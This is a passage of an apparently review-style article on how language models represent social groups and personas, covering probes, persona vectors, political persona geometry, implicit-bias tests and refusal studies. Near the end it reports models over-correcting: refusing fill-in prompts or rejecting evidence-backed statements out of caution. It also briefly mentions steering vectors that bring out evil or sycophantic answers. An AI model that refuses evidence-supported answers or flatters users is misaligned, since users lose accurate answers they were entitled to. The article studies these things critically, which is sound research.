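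This method is fast because one backward pass covers every layer, while ordinary patching needs a separate run for each. But the estimate can be poor when the two runs differ a lot, because the rates change between them.

The estimated influence peaked at the final layer in all three models. This was later than the probe's peak by 53% of the network's depth in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen. The layer where a stereotype is easiest to read is therefore a poor guide to where it affects the answer most. A peak at the final layer would be unsurprising for any topic, because everything that affects the answer has to pass through it. The influence can also start earlier, as in Llama, where it was already detectable at layer 11, before the probe reached its best score.

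The researchers also removed individual sparse autoencoder features and measured the change in bias on another benchmark. Of the 139 features with a description, 123 matched the social category the researchers had selected them for, but removing the features had unpredictable effects. With one autoencoder for Llama, 62.5% of the measured changes reduced bias, compared with only 43.4% with another autoencoder for the same model. For disability, removal increased bias on average in Llama and reduced it in Gemma.

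### A signal that tracks the output

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, found a closer link between activations and output. They gave five assistant models pairs of conversations that each ended with a request for five movies. In one conversation of each pair, the user's messages hinted at an identity without stating it, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games. The hints describe the user, so this isn't a persona prompt either.

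For each pair, they measured how much the hints changed the activations at the last token:

signal = ‖a_hints − a_neutral‖ / ‖a_request‖.

The double bars denote the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares), and a_request is the model's activations when the input is only the movie request. Yan and colleagues averaged the signal over the ten layers where patching most affected the model's next token. They compared this average with how much the plot summaries of the recommended movies differed between the two conversations.

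Across the 50 pairs for each kind of hint, the correlation reached 0.87 in Llama 3 8B for hints that the user was Asian. For hints that the user was Black, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the five models. Hints that the user was white didn't significantly change any model's recommendations, and the correlation for those hints was at most 0.34.

The signal measures only the size of the change, so it can't identify a group. It may also track the conversation's topic. A model that suggests *Black Panther* after a chat about Kwanzaa could be following the topic without representing the user as Black. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't separate these explanations. Testing conversations with hints about sailing would show whether the signal tracks any change of topic equally well.

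They also tested whether removing the signal changes the recommendations. For each kind of hint, they averaged the differences in activations and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction v. While the model wrote its answer, they replaced the activations h with

h′ = h − α(v · h)v.

Setting α = 1 removes the part of h along v. The experiments used values up to α = 5, which multiplies that part by −4 and pushes the model strongly in the opposite direction.

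The 18 settings covered three models and conversations that combined two kinds of hint. With the best α for each setting, the intervention reduced the hint's effect on the movies' plots in 15 settings, but the share of movies that an AI judge associated with the targeted identity fell significantly in only seven. In Mistral, the intervention on gender cut the share of gender-typed movies by 17 percentage points and left the share of race-typed movies almost unchanged. In Qwen3 8B, the intervention on race also reduced the share of age-typed movies.

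This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the model uses group identity, because changing the activations changed the output. In one Qwen3 setting with α = 1, removing the real direction had about five times the effect of a random change of the same size. With α = 5, random changes also shifted the plots, so some of the larger effects probably come from disturbing the network.

### What does a successful probe establish?

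If a probe can tell from a model's activations whether a persona prompt said "Asian woman" or "white woman", this shows only that the identity is readable at that layer, for prompts like those in the test. Such a result is expected because the words are in the prompt. Hu and colleagues found that their probes identified race more accurately when it was stated than when it was only hinted at, for example by a patient's language, as one would expect if recognizing the word is part of the task.

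Researchers also need to check that the probe isn't just learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for this in 2019. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) explains that a control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can then succeed only by memorizing each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 92% on the real task and 60% on the control has a selectivity of 32 points. If it scored 90% on the control, the 92% would be little evidence that the model encodes the property being probed.

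Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model represents groups accurately or that its answers depend on the information the probe detects. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) points out that a network can encode a property incidentally. For example, a model might keep track of "Asian" so that it can repeat the word later, but not use that information when it chooses an adjective.

Researchers have to intervene on a model to test whether it uses a property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model, and measured the effect on its predictions. As a control, they removed the same number of directions at random. How well a probe could read a property was not correlated with how much the property mattered to the task.

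For the stereotype of the quiet Asian woman, a similar test would remove the difference between "Asian" and "white" from the activations and count how often "quiet" still appears. Removing a random direction instead would show how much of the change comes from disrupting the activations in general. The researchers should also train a new probe after the removal to check that the information is gone. Yan and colleagues didn't do this in their movie study, so they can't tell whether they erased the demographic information or only stopped it from affecting the recommendations.

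## Does a persona rearrange the model's concepts?

A persona prompt might change how a model's concepts relate to each other. In its default role, a model might associate "quiet" with "weak", but when it answers as an Asian woman, it might associate "quiet" with "polite" or even "strong". Subtracting a single vector, the difference between "Asian" and "white", from the model's activations wouldn't undo that change. The subtraction makes sense if the persona prompt adds something to the activations and leaves the model's other concepts alone.

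The studies that bear on this mostly combine prompts with internal measurements, but nearly all of them use only post-trained models.

### Personas as added vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to personality traits. They computed a steering vector for each trait from contrasting prompts and called it a "persona vector" (Beckmann and Butlin, *Where is the Mind?*, 2026). They found vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and later for four other traits, including humor. Adding the evil vector to a model's activations brought out malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found such vectors before post-training, although their directions were still changing.

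Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped many characters at once. They prompted three models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 replies for each. They then averaged the activations over the replies in which the model had taken on the role. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The main one ran from characters like bards and ghosts to ones like reviewers and consultants, with the default Assistant near the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues define a similar direction more directly:

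Assistant Axis = average activations in the default role − average activations across the other roles.

Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more willing to take on a role completely and stop calling themselves an AI.

Lu and colleagues also had the base version of Gemma 2 27B read the replies that the post-trained version wrote, and found nearly the same main directions. This is a rare comparison of matched checkpoints. The result suggests that the base model already represented a range of characters and that post-training made one of them the default. But the base model only read the role-play, and the roles weren't chosen to represent social groups, so the result provides little evidence about stereotypes.

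A persona may need more than one direction. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, train a probe to tell whether a prompt includes a persona, then remove the direction that the probe uses, with the formula from Yan and colleagues' movie study (α = 1). They train a new probe on what remains and repeat until no probe does better than chance. The removed directions form the persona's subspace, which splits the activations into a persona part and a content part. The researchers can then turn the persona up or down:

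new activations = content part + β × persona part.

Setting β = 0 removes the persona and β = 2 doubles it, whereas a steering vector of fixed length adds the same amount no matter how strong the persona already is.

Malik and ElSherief tested six personas, including one that uses emojis and one that reflects Indian culture. In Llama 3 8B, using a subspace to weaken the Indian-culture persona cut its score in the answers by 79%, and using the subspace to strengthen it raised the score by 93%. Adding or subtracting a single average vector had almost no effect. For a persona that refuses requests, however, only the single vector reduced refusals significantly.

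Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, argue that personas lie on a curved surface. If so, the straight-line distance between two personas can be misleading, just as a tunnel through the Earth would be shorter than the route a ship has to sail. They recorded activations for about 2,000 personas in three models and estimated that the surface has 15 to 23 dimensions. To test each distance measure, they compared one persona with two others and checked whether the measure placed it closer to the one that behaved more like it. In Llama 3.1 8B, straight-line distance was right 62.1% of the time and distance along the surface 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. A measure that gave some directions more weight but assumed no curvature scored 64.3%, so about a third of the improvement didn't require a curved surface.

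All of these methods describe a persona's location as a point or a set of directions. They would find such a location whether or not the persona also changed how the model's other concepts relate to each other.

### What an added vector can't change

Suppose the activations for "kind" are (3, 1) and those for "cruel" are (1, 1). The difference between them is (2, 0). If a persona adds (5, 5) to both, they become (8, 6) and (6, 6), but the difference is still (2, 0). In general,

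(h₁ + v) − (h₂ + v) = h₁ − h₂.

Adding the same vector to every concept's representation at a layer can't change the direction from "cruel" to "kind", or the angle between that direction and the one from "weak" to "strong". If a persona changes such angles, it must do more than add one vector at that layer.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, tested this for instructions about tasks instead of personas. They gave models the same stories with different questions, such as what a story was about or what emotion it expressed. They then looked for a rule that would convert the activations under one question into those under the other. Adding a single vector explained the largest share of the change. But it couldn't explain why stories that expressed the same emotion moved closer together when the question was about emotion. That required the rule

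f(x) = b + (x − a)M,

where a and b are vectors and the matrix M lets each new number depend on a mixture of the old ones. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte put the converted activations back into the model, adding a vector was enough to change many answers, but mixing brought them closer to the answers that the second question produced.

Adding a vector can also rearrange the model's concepts, so the success of persona vectors isn't evidence against rearrangement. Later layers process different inputs differently, so a vector added early can affect some concepts more than others. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that persona vectors work as "gateway features", which select among computations the model has already learned. In the experiments they cite, steering worked best in the middle layers and had almost no effect in the late ones, as one would expect if the effect depends on later layers responding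 to the vector.

### How political personas change word associations

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) measured these relations directly in *Persona Perspectives*. They tested eight post-trained models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and no base models. They gave each model the instruction "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican". For comparison, they gave no instruction or asked the model to respond as a helpful AI assistant.

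The researchers put each of the 10,000 most common English words into five prompts, such as "When you hear '[word]', what comes to mind?" They recorded the activations at the last token before the model's reply and averaged them over the five prompts. The main results come from layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. After they removed function words and the words they needed for another step, 9,493 words remained.

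They also built 33 semantic axes, each running between two opposites, such as bad and good. For axis f under persona c,

a(f, c) = (1/10) Σⱼ [h(positive wordⱼ, c) − h(negative wordⱼ, c)],

where the sum runs over ten pairs of opposite words and h(word, c) is that word's averaged activations. Every persona has its own version of each axis. The position of a word on an axis is cos(h(word, c), a(f, c)), and the relation between axes f and g is cos(a(f, c), a(g, c)).

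With no persona, a word's position between "conservative" and "liberal" was practically unrelated to its position between "bad" and "good", with a correlation of 0.02 across the 9,493 words. The correlation was 0.21 with the helpful-assistant instruction and 0.75 with the liberal persona, so words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good". With the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" instead, with a correlation of 0.79.

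The angles between the axes changed less than the correlations did. With no persona, the liberal and good directions were close to perpendicular. Their cosine was 0.39 under the liberal persona (about 67 degrees) and −0.47 under the conservative persona (about 118 degrees). The correlations can be stronger than the cosines because the words' positions vary more in some directions than in others. If they vary most in a direction that both axes partly share, their positions on the two axes will be strongly correlated even when the axes are far from parallel.

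Other concepts moved too:

| Cosine between | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and "us" (rather than "them") | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| Liberal and good | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| Collective (rather than individual) and strong | 0.35 | 0.02–0.07 |
| Soft (rather than hard) and strong | −0.26 | −0.55 |
| Soft and good | 0.02 | −0.29 |

Adding a single vector to every word at layer 24 would not have changed any of these cosines. Some relations did hold across personas. "Lawyer" stayed close to "attorney", and the direction from cruel to kind stayed close to the direction from bad to good. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) similarly argues that relations among a model's concepts remain largely consistent across contexts.

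The measurement comes right before the reply, so part of it may reflect what the model is about to write. A model playing a conservative will probably generate something positive about "conservative", and its activations may already encode that praise. Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the analysis with activations averaged over the whole prompt except the persona instruction. The differences followed nearly the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.95, but were only about half as large.

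### Do the changes match partisan language?

To see whether different models change in the same way, Kozlowski and colleagues took the cosine between each pair of axes in each model and subtracted its value under the conservative persona from its value under the liberal persona. The 33 axes form 528 pairs, so each model has 528 differences. The average correlation between two models' differences was 0.84. The subtraction removes whatever stays the same under both personas, so this correlation isn't just because the models have similar concepts in general.

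They also trained word2vec, an older and much simpler kind of language model, separately on liberal and conservative text, using 69 million tokens of news, political podcasts and campaign emails from each side. The differences between the two word2vec models had an average correlation of 0.64 with the differences between the personas. So telling a language model to be a conservative has some of the same effects as training a small model only on conservative text.

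Partisan loyalty may account for much of this agreement. The liberal–conservative axis changed far more than any other, and it appears in 32 of the 528 pairs. Leaving those pairs out would show how well the models and the partisan text agree on subtler matters, such as whether softness is good. Correlation also doesn't measure how large the differences are, so it can't distinguish a good imitation from a caricature that exaggerates every difference.

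People who write podcasts and fundraising emails aren't typical voters, so a better comparison would have ordinary liberals and conservatives rate the same words on the same scales.

### Does the new arrangement affect answers?

If the new angles matter, steering the model toward one concept should also affect its judgments about related ones. For example, if "feminine" is closer to "good" under the liberal persona, steering toward "feminine" should lead the model to rate words as better under that persona.

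Kozlowski and colleagues asked the models whether they associated a word more with "good" or "bad", or with the two ends of another axis, while they steered along a different axis, in both directions, with a vector about a third as long as the activations. They measured the effect on log P(positive answer) − log P(negative answer), averaged over 1,000 words. There are 33 × 32 = 1,056 ways to steer along one axis and ask about another. The table gives the correlation in Llama 3.1 8B between these side effects and the cosines measured under each persona:

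| Side effects measured under | Same persona's cosines | Assistant's cosines | Opposite persona's cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal persona | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Conservative persona | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Each persona's own cosines predicted its side effects best, but only modestly better than the Assistant's cosines did, because most of the arrangement is common to all the personas. More tellingly, differences between the two personas' cosines predicted the differences between their side effects, with a correlation of 0.69. The rearrangement therefore goes along with changes in how the model answers. But the test covered only one-word answers, with the intervention at the position that produces them, so it doesn't show how much the new arrangement matters in a self-description or a reference letter.

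### Why a probe can mislead under a persona

Researchers often train a probe in the model's default role and then use it in other situations. Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether this is reliable for truth and morality. They trained truth probes on uncontroversial claims from Wikipedia, such as who directed a film, and morality probes on everyday actions, such as lying to a supervisor about being sick. Some probes used all the activations, some used eight sparse autoencoder features, and others used the directions of words like "true" and "false".

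On ordinary statements, the probes were 94% to 99% accurate with no persona and usually stayed about as accurate with one. The biggest drop was from 97% to 88%, for the sparse autoencoder truth probe under the conservative persona. But the probabilities they gave controversial statements changed a lot. The probe that used all the activations gave the typical liberal claim an 86% probability of being true with no persona, 98% under the liberal persona, and well below 50% under the conservative persona. For moral positions that conservatives usually hold, the three kinds of probe gave median probabilities of 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one.

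The probes themselves stayed the same, so the activations must have moved. Adding one vector to all of them wouldn't explain the results. A linear probe calculates

log-odds of "true" = u · h + b,

where h is the activations and u and b are fixed, and adding v to every h would change the log-odds by u · v for every statement. Instead, switching from the liberal persona to the conservative one lowered the scores of liberal claims and raised those of conservative claims. Other models showed broadly similar patterns, although one truth probe for Gemma 3 4B moved the wrong way on conservative claims. A language model had also decided which side would endorse each statement, so some of the labels may be wrong.

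The probe can't show whether the model now represents the conservative claims as true, because the true statements in its training data are also the ones the Assistant would call true. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, illustrates the problem with a game in which a model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with allies may detect either the truth or the expected answer, because the two always match. In one version of the game, such a probe ranked true and false cases almost perfectly backward in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation ranked them perfectly, so the information about the truth was still there. Similarly, the political results may mean only that the probes detect which claims the current persona would endorse.

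Training a probe in more contexts doesn't always solve the problem. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe with examples in which the user had declared "opposite day" and the model had to give wrong answers. The probe learned to handle those examples, but when the model read a conversation in which an AI came to claim consciousness, the probe's readings on questions about consciousness reversed. Its readings on basic science facts stayed roughly the same. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. The effect was much weaker after science fiction stories, so reading about a topic mattered less than playing a role.

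A probe can also remain useful when a persona changes its scores. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict which tasks Gemma 3 27B prefers in its default role. The probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but under an "evil" persona the order reversed. Steering along the probe's direction changed the choices of every persona they tested. The direction seems to represent something like "what I want to do", and the persona changes which tasks score high on it.

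The same could happen with social groups. A probe trained to detect praise while the model is in its default role might score "quiet" higher when the model answers as an Asian woman. This could mean that the model represents quietness as a virtue in Asian women, or that it predicts the character would approve of her own quietness.

### A picture of the group or an imitation of it?

The model links "conservative" with "good" when it is given a conservative persona, but the link disappears when the persona is removed. The link is therefore evidence that the model has learned how conservatives talk about themselves, not that it has a good opinion of conservatives in general. This is also knowledge about the group, but it differs from a stereotype that an outsider might hold.

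The default role is a more natural place to look for the model's own view of social groups, but the result still depends on the measurement. With no persona, Llama 3.1 8B had almost no association between "liberal" and "good". Yet the probes scored most controversial liberal positions as true or acceptable, and the model tended to endorse them. This may partly be because some of the liberal claims, such as those about climate change, are correct, but a model can also be neutral toward a group's name and still agree with its opinions.

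In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) give another reason to think of personas as imitation. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin, then used truth probes on claims that people accepted at the time but scientists now reject. A prompt alone made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time. The probes scored the outdated beliefs a little higher than other false claims, but still classified them as false. Even after the researchers fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in character, these beliefs moved only 5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one.

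This result may differ from the political results because the two studies used different kinds of claims and measured activations at different positions. Sturgeon and colleagues used claims that are now clearly false, and political personas didn't change the readings of ordinary facts much either. Sturgeon and colleagues also took the activations at the end of the statement, while Kozlowski and colleagues took them just before the reply, where the upcoming answer probably has more influence. Measuring both sets of claims at both positions would show which difference matters.

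Researchers could separate how a model represents a group from how it imitates one by testing the same words under three prompts. The prompts would ask the model to respond as a conservative, to predict how a conservative would respond, or to describe conservatives in its default role. If "conservative" moves toward "good" under the first two prompts but not the third, the model represents the group's outlook without adopting it by default. If it moves only under the first, the shift depends on playing the role.

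### Would race or gender have the same effect?

Political personas are an unusually favorable case for finding rearrangement, because shared opinions define political groups. A model can infer much more about what a character considers good when told to respond as a conservative than when told to respond as an Asian woman. Robbani's map of group opinions was also more accurate for groups defined partly by party than for those defined by race and religion. A race or gender persona should therefore change the model's evaluations less, unless the model assumes everyone in the group thinks alike.

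The political personas affected how one model represented gender. Under the conservative persona, "masculine" was slightly closer than "feminine" to "strong" (a cosine of 0.18), "good" (0.11) and "successful" (0.10). Under the liberal persona, "feminine" leaned weakly toward "us" and several positive words. So a model's associations with one group can depend on which other group its persona belongs to. But this doesn't show what would happen if the persona were a woman.

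A direct test would use the same 33 axes and add axes for the traits in question, such as quiet and loud. Researchers could compare "Respond as an Asian woman" with "Respond as a white woman" and measure whether "quiet" moves toward "good", "weak" or "us". "Respond as a left-handed woman" could again serve as a control, since even the helpful-assistant instruction moved "liberal" a little closer to "good".

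## What can outputs show about bias after safety tuning?

When asked directly whether women are bad at managing people, a model might answer no, but still give the management job to the man in an implicit test. This gap could mean that safety tuning changed the model's explicit answers but not its associations, though the gap alone doesn't establish this.

The idea of testing for implicit bias comes from psychology, where the Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words with two keys. Someone who sorts faster when "Black" shares a key with unpleasant words than when it shares one with pleasant words gets a biased score, even if they sincerely support equality. Psychologists disagree about what the score means. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) explains that, on the traditional view, the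 score reveals attitudes people can't or won't express. A newer view is that it reflects which things people have often encountered together, whatever they think of them. The newer view fits language models better, because they learn from words that occur together. On that view, an implicit score is evidence that a model knows a stereotype, not that it endorses one.

### Pairing words and assigning roles

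Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the psychological test for chatbots in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They first confirmed that GPT-4 did well on explicit tests. One benchmark includes questions such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, didn't work hard enough to keep their job. When the text didn't give the answer, GPT-4 chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

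In their word association test, the model gets two names or group labels and a shuffled list of words, and has to write one of the two labels after each word. Half the words fit the stereotype of one group and half that of the other. The score is

bias = (share of the words given to group A that fit A's stereotype) + (share of the words given to group B that fit B's stereotype) − 1.

A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, 0 means no preference, and −1 means it always did the opposite. In one example, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl" and seven to "boy". Five of the girl's subjects were in the humanities and five of the boy's were in science, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43.

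Bai and colleagues tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health on eight post-trained models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and three sizes of Llama 2. They found significant bias for 19 of the 21. One of the 19 was sexual orientation, where the bias favored gay people.

They also wrote a decision test for each stereotype. For example, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Ben and Julia, then decided who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. Decisions were biased for 19 stereotypes too, though less strongly. GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time instead of comparing two. It answered yes to female students studying science 91% of the time, and to female students studying the humanities every time.

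GPT-4's word associations predicted its decisions. The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high for each one-point rise in the association score. But for this analysis, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, with the word list first. A model that has just written "wedding – Julia" may give Julia the wedding workshop because this matches what it wrote. Running the tasks in separate conversations would rule this out.

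*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applied the decision test to health topics and found that 66.4% of valid decisions followed a discriminatory pattern, compared with 50% expected by chance. In one case, ChatGPT-4o assigned the positive word about following medical advice to John, who is white, and the negative one to Marcus, who is Black, although the prompt didn't describe how either of them behaved.

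None of these tests uses persona prompts or base models. Bai and colleagues say their work doesn't explain the mechanism, and they warn against comparing a model's score with a person's because the human test measures reaction times.

### What else could raise an implicit score?

The explicit and implicit tests differ in the answers they allow, as well as in how openly they test for bias. The benchmark on which GPT-4 did so well lets it answer "not enough info". The word test has no such option, so even a model with no leaning either way has to put a name after every word. If half the words are about offices and half about families, the stereotype is the most obvious way to sort them. Adding "neither" to the word test and removing "not enough info" from the benchmark would show how much of the gap in results comes from the answer options.

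The choice of labels matters too. These are some of GPT-4's scores from the supplement by Bai and colleagues, for a pilot study and a later, larger one:

| What the model pairs with good and bad words | Pilot | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| The words "black" and "white" | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Black and white Americans' surnames | 0.321 | −0.003 |
| Hispanic and white Americans' surnames | 0.892 | −0.002 |

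English speakers also use "black" in phrases like "black mood", "black market" and "black magic", so some of the first score may have nothing to do with people. The surnames avoid that problem, but GPT-4 may not have connected them with a group. For example, one of the surnames for Black Americans was Johnson, which many white Americans also have. The score for Hispanic names fell from 0.892, which is a reason not to rely on any single run.

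Even a one-sentence instruction changes the result. When Bai and colleagues told GPT-4 to treat people of all races, religions, genders and so on equally, its average score fell by 40%, from 0.40 to 0.24. Because the score depends on the instructions, it doesn't directly measure what the model has learned.

### Do models hide bias when the test is obvious?

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) make the strongest version of the argument in *Redirected, Not Removed*. They work for Enkrypt AI, an AI security vendor with a commercial interest in showing that models' own safeguards fall short. They tested seven models from 2025 and 2026 for nine types of bias, including caste, accent and political party, using seven tasks that they ordered from explicit to implicit.

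One example from Kumar and colleagues concerns Brahmins, traditionally the priestly caste in India, and Chamars, whom others long treated as untouchable. A model refuses to choose when asked which of the two should lead a temple committee, but it picks the Brahmin to fill the blank in "The ____ person was considered pure and sacred". They conclude that alignment suppresses bias where the model can recognize a test and leaves the associations intact elsewhere.

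Models also refused fill-in-the-blank prompts more often when the description was negative than when it was positive. For race, they refused 13.6% of prompts with a negative description, such as "criminal", and 3.4% of those with a positive one, such as "refined". For caste the rates were 8.7% and 1.0%, and for social class 1.3% and 0.5%. When the models did answer, they nearly always chose the stereotyped group, whether the description was positive or negative.

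This fits the flattering portraits in *Marked Personas*. But models may also refuse prompts containing words like "criminal" no matter which group the prompts mention. A control comparing left-handed and right-handed people would show whether they do. The safeguard is also weak, since the models answered more than 86% of the negative prompts about race.

The main claim runs into trouble with the way the study counts. Its stereotype score is

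stereotype score = stereotyped answers / answered prompts,

so refusals don't affect it. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the decision prompts, which are explicit, and scored 1.00 on the rest. It refused only 1.6% of the sentence completions, which are implicit, and scored 0.574. If refusals are the only replies without a score, the share of all prompts that produced a stereotype is

decisions: (1 − 0.229) × 1.00 ≈ 77%

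sentence completion: (1 − 0.016) × 0.574 ≈ 56%.

The explicit task produced more stereotypes than the implicit one, even when every refusal was counted as a non-stereotyped answer. If an obvious test led the model to suppress its bias, the explicit task should have produced fewer.

The 77% may be too high. The study lists 2,478 decision prompts but only 1,227 scored answers for this model, and refusals account for fewer than half of the missing ones. Some of the others may have been off topic. If none of the missing replies contained a stereotype, the share falls to 1,227/2,478 ≈ 50%. The same method gives 56% for sentence completion. The two tasks are then close, which is also little evidence of hidden bias.

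The other models don't rescue the claim. Averaged over tasks, explicit scores were higher than implicit ones in four of the seven. Two explicit and two implicit tasks show why the averages mean little:

| Model | Decisions (explicit) | Plausibility (explicit) | Fill in the blank (implicit) | Story continuation (implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
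| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Grok 4.1, no reasoning | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.26 |

Scores are near 1 when the model has to name a group, whether the task is explicit or implicit. They are lowest for story continuation, which offers three endings, one of them neutral. The format seems to matter more than whether the model could recognize a test of bias.

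The formats also make the scores hard to compare. Kumar and colleagues treat 0.5 as neutral throughout, but random choice would give 0.33 with three endings and 0.25 with four castes. In the plausibility task, the sentence about the marginalized group always comes first, so a preference for first or second place would look like bias or fairness. In one implicit task, the prompt tells the model to assign roles "based on common societal perceptions", so following the instruction means reporting the stereotype. GPT-5.4-mini did so in only 7% of its scored answers, which means it mostly avoided a stereotype on an implicit task.

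The study does support the more modest conclusion that relying on just one test can be badly misleading, since Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.16 on plausibility and 0.87 on sentence completion. But Kumar and colleagues tested no base models. They call Grok "less aligned" because it rarely refused and scored high on most tasks, then use its results as evidence of what happens without alignment. Grok's own base model would have been a fairer comparison.

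Refusals, like their absence, can mislead. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Silenced Biases* that a benchmark that counts refusals as fair answers can make a model look less biased than it is.

### When caution overrides the evidence

Safety tuning could also overcorrect and make a model reject a negative statement about a member of a stereotyped group even when the text supports it. *The Wrong Kind of Right* (Deng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,032 pairs of short stories. In one pair, parents are choosing between two babysitters, a transgender woman and a man. Both versions say that one babysitter has been a bad influence on the children and that the parents don't trust this person. They differ only in which babysitter is described this way. GPT-5.5 agreed that the man was untrustworthy with kids, but when the description applied to the transgender woman,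 it answered no and warned against generalizing from gender identity.

Deng and colleagues measure errors in both directions:

over-correction rate = pairs with only the stereotyped person's question wrong / pairs with the other person's question right

bias rate = pairs with only the other person's question wrong / pairs with the stereotyped person's question right.

All 25 post-trained models over-corrected in some pairs, at rates from 4.7% to 18.9%, while seven human annotators, who answered a smaller set of questions, never did. But if a model makes careless mistakes, some will count as over-correction and others as bias. GPT-5.4-nano had the highest over-correction rate, but it seems more unreliable than overly cautious, because its bias rate was 25.0% and it got more than half of all the questions wrong.

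GPT-5.4 is a better example of over-correction. It correctly answered about 1,396 questions about the other person, but failed the matching question about the stereotyped person in about 246 of those pairs. The reverse happened in only about 79 pairs. By the significance marks in the study's results, over-correction was more common than bias in nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the study's text names only seven. Bias was more common in six models, and the other ten showed no clear difference.

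When Deng and colleagues began the story with a reminder such as "It is not okay to assume" that gay men are more likely to have AIDS, over-correction rose in every model, by between 2.6 and 64.3 percentage points. But they added the reminder only to the story about the stereotyped person. A model might take any such sentence as a hint to answer no, so the other story needed a matching reminder, for instance about men and babysitting.

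This study compares base models with their post-trained versions, though without personas. The over-correction rate rose from 1.3% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to 6.2% in the post-trained version, and from 4.6% to 6.3% in Gemma 3 27B. In Mistral 7B it fell from 12.3% to 5.7%, but Deng and colleagues set that result aside because the base model answered no to most questions.

The increase in Llama's over-correction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the right answer is "yes" in every story and a model that always says "yes" would never over-correct. The base model answered 98.4% of the questions about the other person correctly, but this could be because it used the evidence in the stories or because it tended to say "yes". After post-training, Llama's bias rate and over-correction rate were both 6.2%, so it made equally many mistakes in each direction. Post-training made it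 answer "no" more often, but not especially about stereotyped groups. Stories in which the right answer is "no" would show whether the base model was using the evidence.

Over-correction can also limit what persona prompts show. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave three aligned models personas with antisocial and self-interested attitudes and found that the models couldn't fully play them. A researcher who uses such models to simulate a population will get too few unpleasant people. If a model portrays a group's members as uniformly kind, that may be weak evidence of how the model represents that group, because it might portray anyone that way.

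### When the persona is the explicit test

Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *The Hidden Bias*, are unusual in using persona prompts for the explicit test of bias rather than the implicit one. They gave eight post-trained models the prompt "Suppose you are a {persona}" and asked whether they agreed with the statements of the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on an economic and a social scale. The 19 personas included a woman, a white person, a Canadian and a French speaker. For the implicit test, they removed the persona and gave the quiz in another language. They tested no base models and measured no activations.

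Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers barely changed when it was given a French-speaking persona. When the quiz was in French, they moved 0.24 to the right on the economic scale and 0.22 toward authoritarian views on the social scale. Both scales run from −1 to 1. Löhr and colleagues conclude that stereotypes are stronger when language brings them out implicitly. But Llama 4's answers moved more on the economic scale when it was told in English that it was an Italian speaker (0.38) than when it was given the quiz in Italian (0.27).

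The two tests may measure different things. The answer to an English persona prompt about what a French speaker would think depends on how the model represents French speakers. A quiz in French has no questions about French speakers, but its language changes which training text is most relevant, and the translation may make a statement sound milder or harsher. A model could therefore answer differently in French without associating French speakers with any political view. Asking in French for the views of an English speaker would help separate the effect of the language from that of the group.

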